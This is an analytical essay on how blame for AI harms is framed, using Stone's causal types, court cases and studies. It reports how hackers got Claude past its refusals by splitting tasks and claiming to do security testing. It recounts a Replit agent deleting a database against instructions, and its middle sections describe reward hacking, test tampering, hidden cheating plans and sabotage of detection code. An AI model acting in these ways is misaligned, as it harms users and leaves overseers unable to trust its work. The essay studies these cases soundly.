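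The repository's coders also used "intentional" more broadly than Stone does. They applied it to any harm that was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a company that foresees injuries it does not want would count as causing them intentionally. Stone would call that a calculated risk. This difference affects any comparison between the repository's figures and a study of causal stories.

In 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing that it will. Their example is an AI agent that manages a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it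 doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations and systems, none of them at fault on their own.

Engineers may need to know who intended a harm even if they have no interest in blaming anyone. A malicious user will look for a way around a safeguard, but a worn-out transmission line will not, so ordinary testing does more to prevent mistakes than misuse.

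The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both unreliable systems and systems that escape human control as malfunctions. Shah and his colleagues would put many cases of lost control under misalignment instead. The two groups differ over whether a system's own aims deserve a category separate from ordinary failures, though they may agree about what would happen in such a case.

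That choice depends partly on what one thinks an AI system is. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), Boine points out that people use "AI" for both a statistical filter that screens job applications and a chatbot that imitates emotional intimacy. She argues that what policymakers believe AI is determines what they regulate. Someone who pictures the filter will look for a careless employer, while someone who pictures the chatbot may be more willing to treat the system as an agent.

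### The readings on Stone's grid

The table below matches the main categories to Stone's types. The mapping is an interpretation. No source establishes it, and none of the five classifications is presented as an application of Stone's work.

| Reading of the harm | Whose action matters | Stone's type |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user's, with the AI system as an instrument | Intentional, with a mechanical element |
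| Accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | No one's | Accidental |
| Accident that the developer or deployer could have foreseen | The developer's or deployer's | Inadvertent |
| Accident that the developer or deployer foresaw and accepted | The developer's or deployer's | Calculated risk |
| Structural risk | Many actors', with none in control | Complex |
| Misalignment | Disputed | Depends on whose intention counts |

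A deployer is whoever puts the system into use, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software. The developer and deployer can be the same company.

Misuse is the easiest entry to defend, because all five classifications refer to a person or state that wanted a harmful result or at least acted unethically. The mechanical element needs more argument, since an AI system, unlike a landmine, can choose its own steps. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts AI systems among the actors that can cause an event, but denies that they can be morally responsible for it. It calls them "non-voluntary actors" because they cannot choose not to act as they do. On this view, a system can select among thousands of possible steps and still have no will of its own in Stone's sense. Philosophers who think that some AI systems can act for reasons would reject this part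 of the mapping.

Accident needs three rows in the table because the usual definition of an AI accident leaves out what the developer knew. A system that behaves in unintended ways may have done something no engineer could have predicted, or something employees had warned about for a year. Stone's accidental cell covers only the first case.

Cases that clearly belong in the accidental cell are hard to find. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, a district of Brussels, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2¹², the amount a computer would add if a single binary digit in its memory switched from zero to one. Experts found no fault in the software and suspected that a cosmic ray had flipped the digit. A cosmic ray is nobody's fault, but engineers already knew that radiation could cause such errors, and they could buy memory that detects them. An accuser could therefore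 argue that the people who chose the computer had been careless.

Structural risk belongs under complex causes because no single agent controls it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

### Misuse: the espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, reported that a group of hackers had used Claude for espionage. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data, while people made a few important decisions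 in each attack.

Claude's developers had trained it to refuse requests for such attacks. The hackers got around this by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and by presenting the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Under criminal law, someone who gets an unsuspecting courier to deliver a bomb is guilty of the bombing, and the courier, called an innocent agent, is not. The hackers were in much the same position as the bomber, so this is an intentional story about them, with Claude as the instrument.

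Claude was not a very reliable tool for the hackers. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. These errors slowed the hackers down, but the case is still misuse because they intended the harm.

The same facts fit a second causal story, in which Anthropic sold a tool that could attack thirty organizations and its safeguards failed against fairly simple deception. The hackers are still guilty in this story, but the company's part in the harm is inadvertent, or a calculated risk if it expected some attacks of this kind. Anthropic disclosed the failure and described how it had banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection, but its report was mainly about a sophisticated enemy. Stone would have expected a company to prefer that emphasis, though Anthropic also had good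 reason to warn other companies about the hackers. The company held most of the evidence, and some security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for outsiders to check its account.

Victims do not always accept that the misuse of a product excuses the company that made it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a man who alleges that its chatbot, ChatGPT, helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder, then dropped the case for lack of evidence. If his allegation is true, this was plainly misuse, and his wife was the intentional cause. Like the critics of the carmakers in the 1960s, he can accept that a user did wrong and still argue that the manufacturer should have made the harm harder to cause.

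### Accident: the Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit that could write and run programs from ordinary English instructions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

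The agent also produced messages that called the deletion a catastrophic error of judgment and attributed it to panic. Many news stories repeated these messages as a confession. They are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it deleted a database will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that caused the deletion.

Nobody wanted the database wiped, so this was an AI accident under any of the classifications. Whether it was accidental or inadvertent in Stone's sense depends on what Replit could have foreseen. Programmers deleted live databases by mistake long before they used AI agents. In January 2017, a tired engineer at the software company GitLab removed about 300 gigabytes of live data while trying to fix another problem, and customers lost around six hours of work. Software companies commonly guard against this by keeping a separate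 copy of the database for development, where a mistake does little damage.

Replit had not separated development databases from live ones by default. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that the company would separate them automatically and add a mode in which users could plan changes without the agent making any. If a well-known precaution would have prevented the harm, the harm belongs in the inadvertent cell. The company could not have known which command the agent would run, but it did not need to know that to limit what any command could destroy.

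Others blamed Lemkin for letting an experimental agent work on data he cared about. This is also an inadvertent story, with the customer as the careless party, like the managers' complaint that workers don't wear their protective gear. It is less convincing here because Replit advertised its product to people who could not program and could hardly know that professionals keep two databases.

Masad's prompt apology was unusual. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harms involving AI, and found formal responses tagged in only 48. A response was no more likely when the responsible company could be identified, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew few formal responses or none. The database relies on what journalists cover and volunteers submit, so its proportions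 may not hold for AI harms in general. But the result suggests that identifying a cause and an agent does not ensure that the agent will answer for the harm.

### Structure, and the people inside it

The best test of the structural category is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which is the standard accident story. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it, investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

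Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineers would not have been enough, because they would have faced the same pressures. That is probably right, but the explanation also makes some individuals look worse. In the first version people had only built an imperfect vision system, whereas in the second, particular people disabled a brake, knowing its purpose. One can describe their decision as a product of market competition and still call it a calculated risk. The structural account explains why they took that risk, but not whether the reason excuses them.

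In 2019, a prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road but had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had looked further back in the chain of causes. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

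This is consistent with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern about accounts that stop at the last step, and with Stone's view that complex explanations do badly in politics. But a criminal court is not a fair test of either, because it can try only the defendants in front of it. Porter and her colleagues describe the related "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people influence what a system does that it is hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. A prosecutor who cannot solve that problem may charge the person who was in the car instead.

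### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the two sides disagree over whether a death resulted from the user's misuse or from a defective design. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

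The family blamed the design of the product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The survivors at Buffalo Creek made the same kind of argument about the dam when they pointed to a precaution that somebody could have taken. The family's version is harsher, because a company that already uses a precaution to protect copyright cannot easily say it never thought of it.

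OpenAI answered in November 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It said he had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also said he had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of eleven, and that by his own account people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

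In the five classifications, "misuse" refers to spies, criminals and propagandists turning a system against other people. OpenAI's answer applies the word to a boy in distress who broke a rule in a contract, which was probably not misuse in the narrower sense used for AI risks. Both uses direct attention to the user, and anyone who learned the word from the policy papers may hear an accusation of malice that the company did not make.

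"Misuse" is also a legal term. Under California law, misuse of a product excuses the manufacturer completely only if it was so unusual that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, which helps to explain why "unforeseeable use" appears in the company's list. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. The terms of service are therefore awkward evidence for OpenAI, because in forbidding these conversations the company had evidently foreseen that people might have them.

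Much of the disagreement about cause could remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Porter and her colleagues recommend counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. By that test, Adam's illness, the failures of people around him and ChatGPT's replies could all be causes of his death. OpenAI's phrase "caused or contributed to" allows for this. The family would still have to show that the replies were a necessary part of such a set, which is very difficult to do for a suicide. But evidence of his earlier suicidal thoughts would not by itself rule out the replies as a cause.

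The plaintiffs in these cases have moved towards alleging intent, as Stone would have predicted. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on conversations about self-harm before Adam's death, and their lawyers began to describe the company's conduct as intentional rather than recklessly indifferent. Other families had filed similar suits by November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes eight of the cases, based on the plaintiffs' motion. Four of them, not including *Raine*, allege a violation of the state law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide.

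The families may not need to prove anything so serious. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, much as *Griggs* held employers responsible for discriminatory tests they had adopted in good faith. But strict product liability applies to products, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence, which requires showing that the company did not take reasonable care. A harsher story would still help the families if they win, because a California jury can award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

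No court has decided between the two accounts. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, granted a request to coordinate the lawsuits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts twelve and reports that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen, including the Raine case. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and that the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

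### Does "accident" excuse too much?

Calling harm from AI an "accident" may remove blame from the developer, just as calling it "misuse" can direct blame at the user. The AI researcher David Krueger made this objection to "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post about existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, and thought that calling the result an accident would excuse people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He also thought "misuse" was wrong, because it suggests a villain who got exactly the result he wanted, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought the real problem was that people will accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for a large personal benefit.

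Several readers replied that the word "accident" does not have this effect. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of someone who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. Nobody would excuse the driver because the crash was described as accidental. Byrnes also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. John Wentworth said that he associated the word with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Engineers often use it this way, for any unplanned and unwanted loss.

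Medical and news editors have shared Krueger's worry. In 2001 the *British Medical Journal* told its contributors to stop using "accident" for injuries and the events that cause them, because most are predictable and preventable. In 2016 the Associated Press advised journalists to avoid the word for a crash when someone has alleged negligence, because readers may think it exonerates the person responsible. These editors were judging how readers would understand the word, and did not prove that it changes whom people blame. But they had less reason than AI researchers to care who wins Krueger's argument, and they saw the same problem in descriptions of much more familiar harms.

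Both sides can be right about the word "accident", because it has different connotations for different audiences. An engineer who reads it may start looking for the missing precaution, while a newspaper reader may conclude that nobody could have prevented what happened. The second reaction matters more in politics. Engineers are used to investigating failures, so it would be risky to assume that a term borrowed from them will also prompt voters to ask for an investigation.

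The obvious replacements for "accident" have problems too. "Malfunction", the term in the International AI Safety Report, suggests a machine that broke, which is one of Stone's examples of an accidental cause. Shah and his colleagues define "mistake" by what the AI system did not know, which leaves open what its developer knew. One commenter on Krueger's post suggested "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, answered that a researcher who does not feel reckless at work would conclude the warning was meant for somebody else. He preferred "accident" partly because it was vaguer, though he thought it made a catastrophe sound minor.

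Krueger preferred "structural", and the best reply came from Shah, two years before the DeepMind classification. Shah said that when a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds to him more like an accusation. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, but "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. He still thought structural risk was often the better description, but acknowledged a rhetorical argument against the term.

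Shah's reply exposes a tension in the original post. Krueger wanted both to blame developers for taking risks they understood and to explain their behaviour by competition and bad incentives. A complex story is good for explaining behaviour but bad for assigning blame, as Stone argued about complex causes in general. The conduct Krueger described most angrily, knowingly endangering others for one's own benefit, is a calculated risk. Another commenter, Seb Farquhar, came close to this when he said that the scenarios Krueger had in mind would lie between accident and misuse. A few months later, Critch and Russell called that conduct "willful indifference", a term that would have served Krueger's purpose better than "structural".

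Krueger's objection to treating accident and misuse as the only possibilities is stronger than his objection to the word "accident". Byrnes continued to defend the word but came to agree that the pair was a poor way to divide the most serious risks. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI system that does what its generals want, whose systems fight a battle that kills everyone. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because neither system has misbehaved and the generals need not be villains. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the systems' designers had intended that outcome. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, which settle some of what a person wants from a system and leave the rest open.

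## Misalignment and whose intention counts

Krueger suggests that intentions are incomplete specifications, which fits how developers train AI systems. A developer who wants working software cannot write down everything that "working" covers, so she picks something she can measure and rewards the system for that. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure.

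Reward hacking is a well-documented way for a system to end up pursuing an aim nobody gave it, and it helps explain why misalignment has no single place on Stone's grid. Developers design the training on purpose, nobody asks for the resulting behaviour, and the system picks its own steps. The harm's place on the grid depends on which of these facts the storyteller emphasises.

### How training can reward cheating

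Suppose that a developer trains a model to write programs and gives it one point whenever a program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time. The model can also read the tests and write a program that simply prints the expected answers, which passes every time. At first it does this in 1 attempt out of 100. A simplified training rule multiplies the probability of each approach by its average score and then rescales the two so that they add up to one. Every round therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.4, or 2.5, and after n rounds the odds are

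(1/99) × 2.5ⁿ.

After five rounds the model cheats about half the time, and after ten rounds it cheats 99 percent of the time. By then the average score, which the developer is watching, has climbed from 0.41 to 0.99. Real training moves in smaller and noisier steps, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

The rule could amplify the trick only because the model had already found it. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how bad behaviour spreads in language models, reward hacking may become more common as models improve because more capable models find more tricks.

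Two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek provide some evidence that reinforcement learning has this effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of what goes wrong when researchers evaluate language models, cites a benchmark that gave models software tools and opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. The difference is large, but it comes from one family of models and one benchmark.

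Rates also depend heavily on the task. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks but only 8 of 1,087 at another. METR suspected that the model cheated more on the first set because it could see the scoring code. In some cases it tampered with the timer that measured a program's speed. *EvalSafetyGap* sensibly cautions against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate.

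Researchers used to call all of this an accident. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei and his colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and they listed reward hacking among five such problems. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. "Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models" (2026) describes reward hacking in that period as a theoretical curiosity. That is a little unfair, because late in 2016 OpenAI reported that a system playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent more than human players.

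Since then, usage has split. The Google DeepMind classification separates misalignment from mistakes, while the International AI Safety Report still counts loss of control as a malfunction. The systems have also changed. Nobody was tempted to say that the boat knew what its designers wanted, but a language model can write out a plan to fool the tests and then carry it out, and the word "accident" fits that behavior poorly.

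### A machine that ran amok

The argument for the accidental cell is the simplest of the four. Stone's examples of accidental causes include machines that run amok. No person wanted the harm, and on most accounts a machine has no will of its own, so the answer to both of Stone's questions is no.

In the example, however, nothing broke, and the model did exactly what its training made likely. When a car careens out of control, a part has usually failed or the driver has lost control. A developer can answer that "amok" describes behaviour nobody guided or wanted, whether or not a part failed, and that seems a fair reading of Stone. But this answer only works for a developer who had no good reason to expect trouble. Researchers have published on reward hacking for a decade, so a company can hardly claim that it had never heard of the problem, though it might still say that it did not foresee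 a particular exploit.

Companies have an interest in telling the accidental story, as Pittston did at Buffalo Creek, because then nobody has to answer for the harm.

### A machine that did as it was trained

Stone's mechanical causes include things that people have trained to produce certain consequences, and developers train AI systems. On this account, the developer's scoring produced the cheating, much as a trainer's treats produce a dog's trick. In this story, someone is to blame, but not the system, and an obvious remedy is to change what the training rewards.

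But in a mechanical cause, somebody intends the result. A dog owner who feeds her barking dog to quiet it is training it to bark without intending to. Similarly, in most reward hacking, the developer's rewards shaped behaviour that nobody chose.

One can defend the placement by saying that the developer wanted a high score and got one. This brings back the ambiguity about machines that work as planned and do harm, because the score is separate from what happens to the user. The mechanical label fits best when a company is happy with what it gets. If a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people in conversation, and the chatbot learns to flatter them late into the night, the company has the long conversations it wanted. The lost sleep is still a side effect, and a company that knew about it would be taking a calculated risk.

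### What developers knew

The inadvertent story starts from the developers' own conduct. They chose the score, they decided how much to check, and they released the system. Checking can be quite cheap. In the example above, a developer who read 100 of the model's programs at the very start, when only 1 in 100 was a cheat, would have had a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, chance of finding at least one. After five rounds, about half of the programs on her desk would have been cheats. (This assumes that she can recognize a cheat when she sees one, which gets harder as the programs get longer.)

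Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for treating such failures as ordinary engineering faults. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that organizations do not give a system important work until it has proved reliable at less important work. A system that took its instructions to absurd lengths would fail those early trials and never be given dangerous work. They regard even deception, where a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, as an engineering problem to work on during development and after release. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they oppose drastic restrictions on AI. In their view, responsibility stays with the companies that build and deploy the systems, and the remedies are familiar ones such as testing, monitoring and limits on what a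 system can access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains most software failures well, but it depends on the trials being safe. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organizations' systems in 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face that July happened during an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that somebody should have contained the test better, which is again a story about careless engineers.

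Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the same facts point to a catastrophe. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training selects for useful behaviour without determining the aims behind it. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sugary food because sugar provides energy, but whose descendants invented sweeteners that provide none. They think a system much more capable than people, with aims only loosely related to its training, would end up killing everyone in pursuit of those aims. They do not claim to know what the aims would be, but argue that the outcome is still predictable, just as someone playing chess against a strong computer can predict who will win without predicting its moves.

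If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a developer who carries on is more than careless. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement in May 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. They can't easily claim later that the idea had never occurred to them, so the harm would count as a calculated risk. However, someone can agree that a risk deserves attention without believing that disaster is nearly certain, and most developers would say that they expect to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly interested in an international agreement that bans everyone from building such a system, rather than in punishing developers.

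Both pairs reject the idea that misalignment comes out of nowhere, but they disagree about whether developers will get to learn from their failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many small failures that each teach engineers something before the stakes rise. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system could behave well while it is weak, and that the first failure of a much stronger one would leave nobody to learn from it. Reward hacking in today's models gives some support to each view, because researchers keep catching it but it keeps coming back in new forms.

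### Can the system be the one that intends?

The last placement treats the AI system as an agent that acts on purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are entitled to describe something as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to think "it wants to trap my queen" than to think about its circuits. By that standard, a model that looks for a way around every new test wants to pass the tests.

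Unlike a chess computer, a language model can write out its plans and answer questions about its behaviour. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model they were training on programming tasks often wrote out its plan to fool the tests before doing so. When they penalized it for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its tricks was consistent with what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, as the Replit case showed. But METR's result suggests that o3 could tell the trick from what the user wanted, which would make ignorance a poor explanation of the cheating.

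It is less clear whether a model that cheats has any wider bad aims. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* covers a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack its tests. During training, this model's deception about tool use rose while the comparison model's fell, but neither showed any misalignment on the study's main measure. Anthropic got a more worrying result in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where those ways worked. When they later asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. One can read this as an agent forming a view of what kind of agent it is, or as a statistical habit, since people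 who describe cheating in writing tend to describe other bad conduct along with it.

Killoran and Park (2026) argue against this placement in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, saying that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything. They define responsibility as requiring a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and argue that AI systems only optimize mathematical functions. Porter and colleagues list several other reasons philosophers have given for the same conclusion: AI systems are not sentient or conscious, do not understand what they do, or cannot act for reasons of their own.

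The point about mathematical functions is weaker than it seems, since one could equally say that a brain only follows the laws of chemistry. But Dennett's test may be too easy to pass, because even a thermostat counts as wanting the room to be at twenty degrees. A stricter test might require a system to keep pursuing the same aim when circumstances change, and to give up other things to achieve it. Some current models may meet this standard in narrow settings, such as getting code to pass a test. In other settings, small changes in the instructions alter their behaviour, which one would not expect if their aims were settled.

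Much of the dispute also conflates intention with blame, which Stone's grid keeps separate. She asks whether someone intended the result, which does not settle whether they deserve blame for it. A two-year-old who climbs on a chair to reach the biscuits acts intentionally, but nobody would sue him if he broke a plate. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial agents could be the source of a moral wrong without being responsible for it. An AI system could likewise belong in the intentional cell even though the usual next step, holding the actor responsible, fails. A developer can retrain it or switch it off, but it has no money to pay compensation, and it is unclear what punishing it would mean.

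A company has no consciousness either, yet courts often attribute intentions to companies. This is useful because a company has assets and its managers respond to fines. A legislature could in principle give an AI system assets too, but the money would most likely come from the developer.

Blaming the system can excuse the people who made or used it, or it can make their position worse. A hospital or an insurer that says the algorithm decided discourages further questions about its own role. But a zoo gains little by explaining that a tiger attacked of its own accord, because visitors will ask why the fence was so low. In American law, the keeper of a wild animal generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful he was. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly use the idea of a system with its own aims as a reason not to build one. A developer who blames the system for a disaster should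 therefore expect somebody to cite that explanation as a reason not to allow such systems at all.

### Whom people blame

Psychologists have begun to test how ordinary people divide the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each used a story in which somebody loses money because an AI system, or a person in its place, hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

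In the first experiment, a user told the system to make money, and the system chose to do it by hacking. On average, the 50 participants gave the system 78 points of blame and the user 45. The second experiment varied who had chosen what.

| Who chose the goal and the means | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the system chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
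| The system chose both, in order to gain influence | 49 | 73 |

The first row is misuse and the other two are forms of misalignment. Participants treated the two forms almost identically, although in one the system had started to seek power for itself. The system's choice of the criminal step seems to have been enough for participants to blame it. But when Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human got about 94 points of blame, some 20 more than the system got for the same decision.

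They then added the developer. In one version, it had discovered in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, it had not run the tests. On Stone's grid, the first developer took a calculated risk and the second was negligent, but participants judged the two about equally. The versions also differed in whether the user meant harm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. If the result holds up, accusers of AI companies may gain less than they expect from proving that a company knew about a danger.

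Bringing in the developer reduced the blame on the user and hardly changed the blame on the system. Something similar happened when Carro and Lagnado described the system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants could give everybody 100 points, so they didn't have to blame one party less in order to blame another more. A short story about bank fraud is very different from a trial, but a user's lawyer could conclude that it helps to name as many other causes as possible.

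Killoran and Park, who teach at a business school, think people's readiness to blame AI systems has a use. Their opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* starts with a 2023 lawsuit by families of deceased patients against the insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90 percent of its denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and that people made the decisions.

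Social scientists have usually regarded blaming a machine as scapegoating that protects the engineers and executives behind it. Killoran and Park accept that danger but argue that complaints about machines also contain information about what went wrong. They sort these complaints into three kinds. In complaints of ignorance, people say they have no idea how the system reached its answer, which suggests that its makers explained too little. In complaints of diminished control, people say the system overruled them or left them no way to step in, which suggests that somebody gave it too much authority. In condemnation, people say the system did something that should never happen, and they want more than a technical repair.

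The scheme could help an investigator who has a thousand complaints to read, and a doctor whom nH Predict had overruled would fit the second kind well, but its authors have not yet tested it. People complain about what they can see, so a patient who condemns an algorithm may know nothing about the manager who set a target for denials. Somebody else would have to use the complaint to find the manager.

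Nguyen and colleagues examined how people reassign blame when an AI system cannot be held at fault. They asked each of 199 Americans to act as a juror in two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm. In one case, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her online videos and staged a fake kidnapping, and her husband paid without checking. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. They divided it again after learning that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault.

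In the first round, 36 percent of the participants gave the system some of the fault. In the second, that share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant answers, depending on the calculation. The range is wide because it is not obvious what should count as a shift. Suppose a juror gives the victim 10 percent, the user 20, the company 40 and the system 30. If she removes the system and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to about 14 percent and the user's to 29. This could be counted as a shift of blame to the victim, or as no change in the juror's view of anybody.

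Either way the victim loses money. Many American states reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault, so on a loss of $100,000 those four points would cost her about $4,300. In the few states that still refuse compensation to anyone partly at fault, a victim whose share rose from zero to 1 percent would lose the whole award.

### The responsibility gap and a banned defence

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a manufacturer responsible because it can predict and control what its product does. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, Matthias wrote, nobody has enough control over its behaviour to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot deserve it either.

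Carro and Lagnado point out that their participants perceived no such gap, since they readily blamed the developer for what the system had chosen to do. This shows that people will fill the gap, but Matthias was asking whether it is fair to do so. A better answer to him is that we do not usually require control over each action before we hold someone responsible. Killoran and Park mention aviation and pharmaceuticals, where engineers often cannot trace every step of a failure and people still hold companies responsible for their decisions about design and release. An AI developer that cannot predict a particular hack can still decide what to test, what the system may access and whether to sell it. A small gap may remain for kinds of harm that no one had imagined.

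California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025). The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

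There was little sign that anyone had escaped liability this way. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no successful example. The only attempt it cited was in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have also tried this defence.

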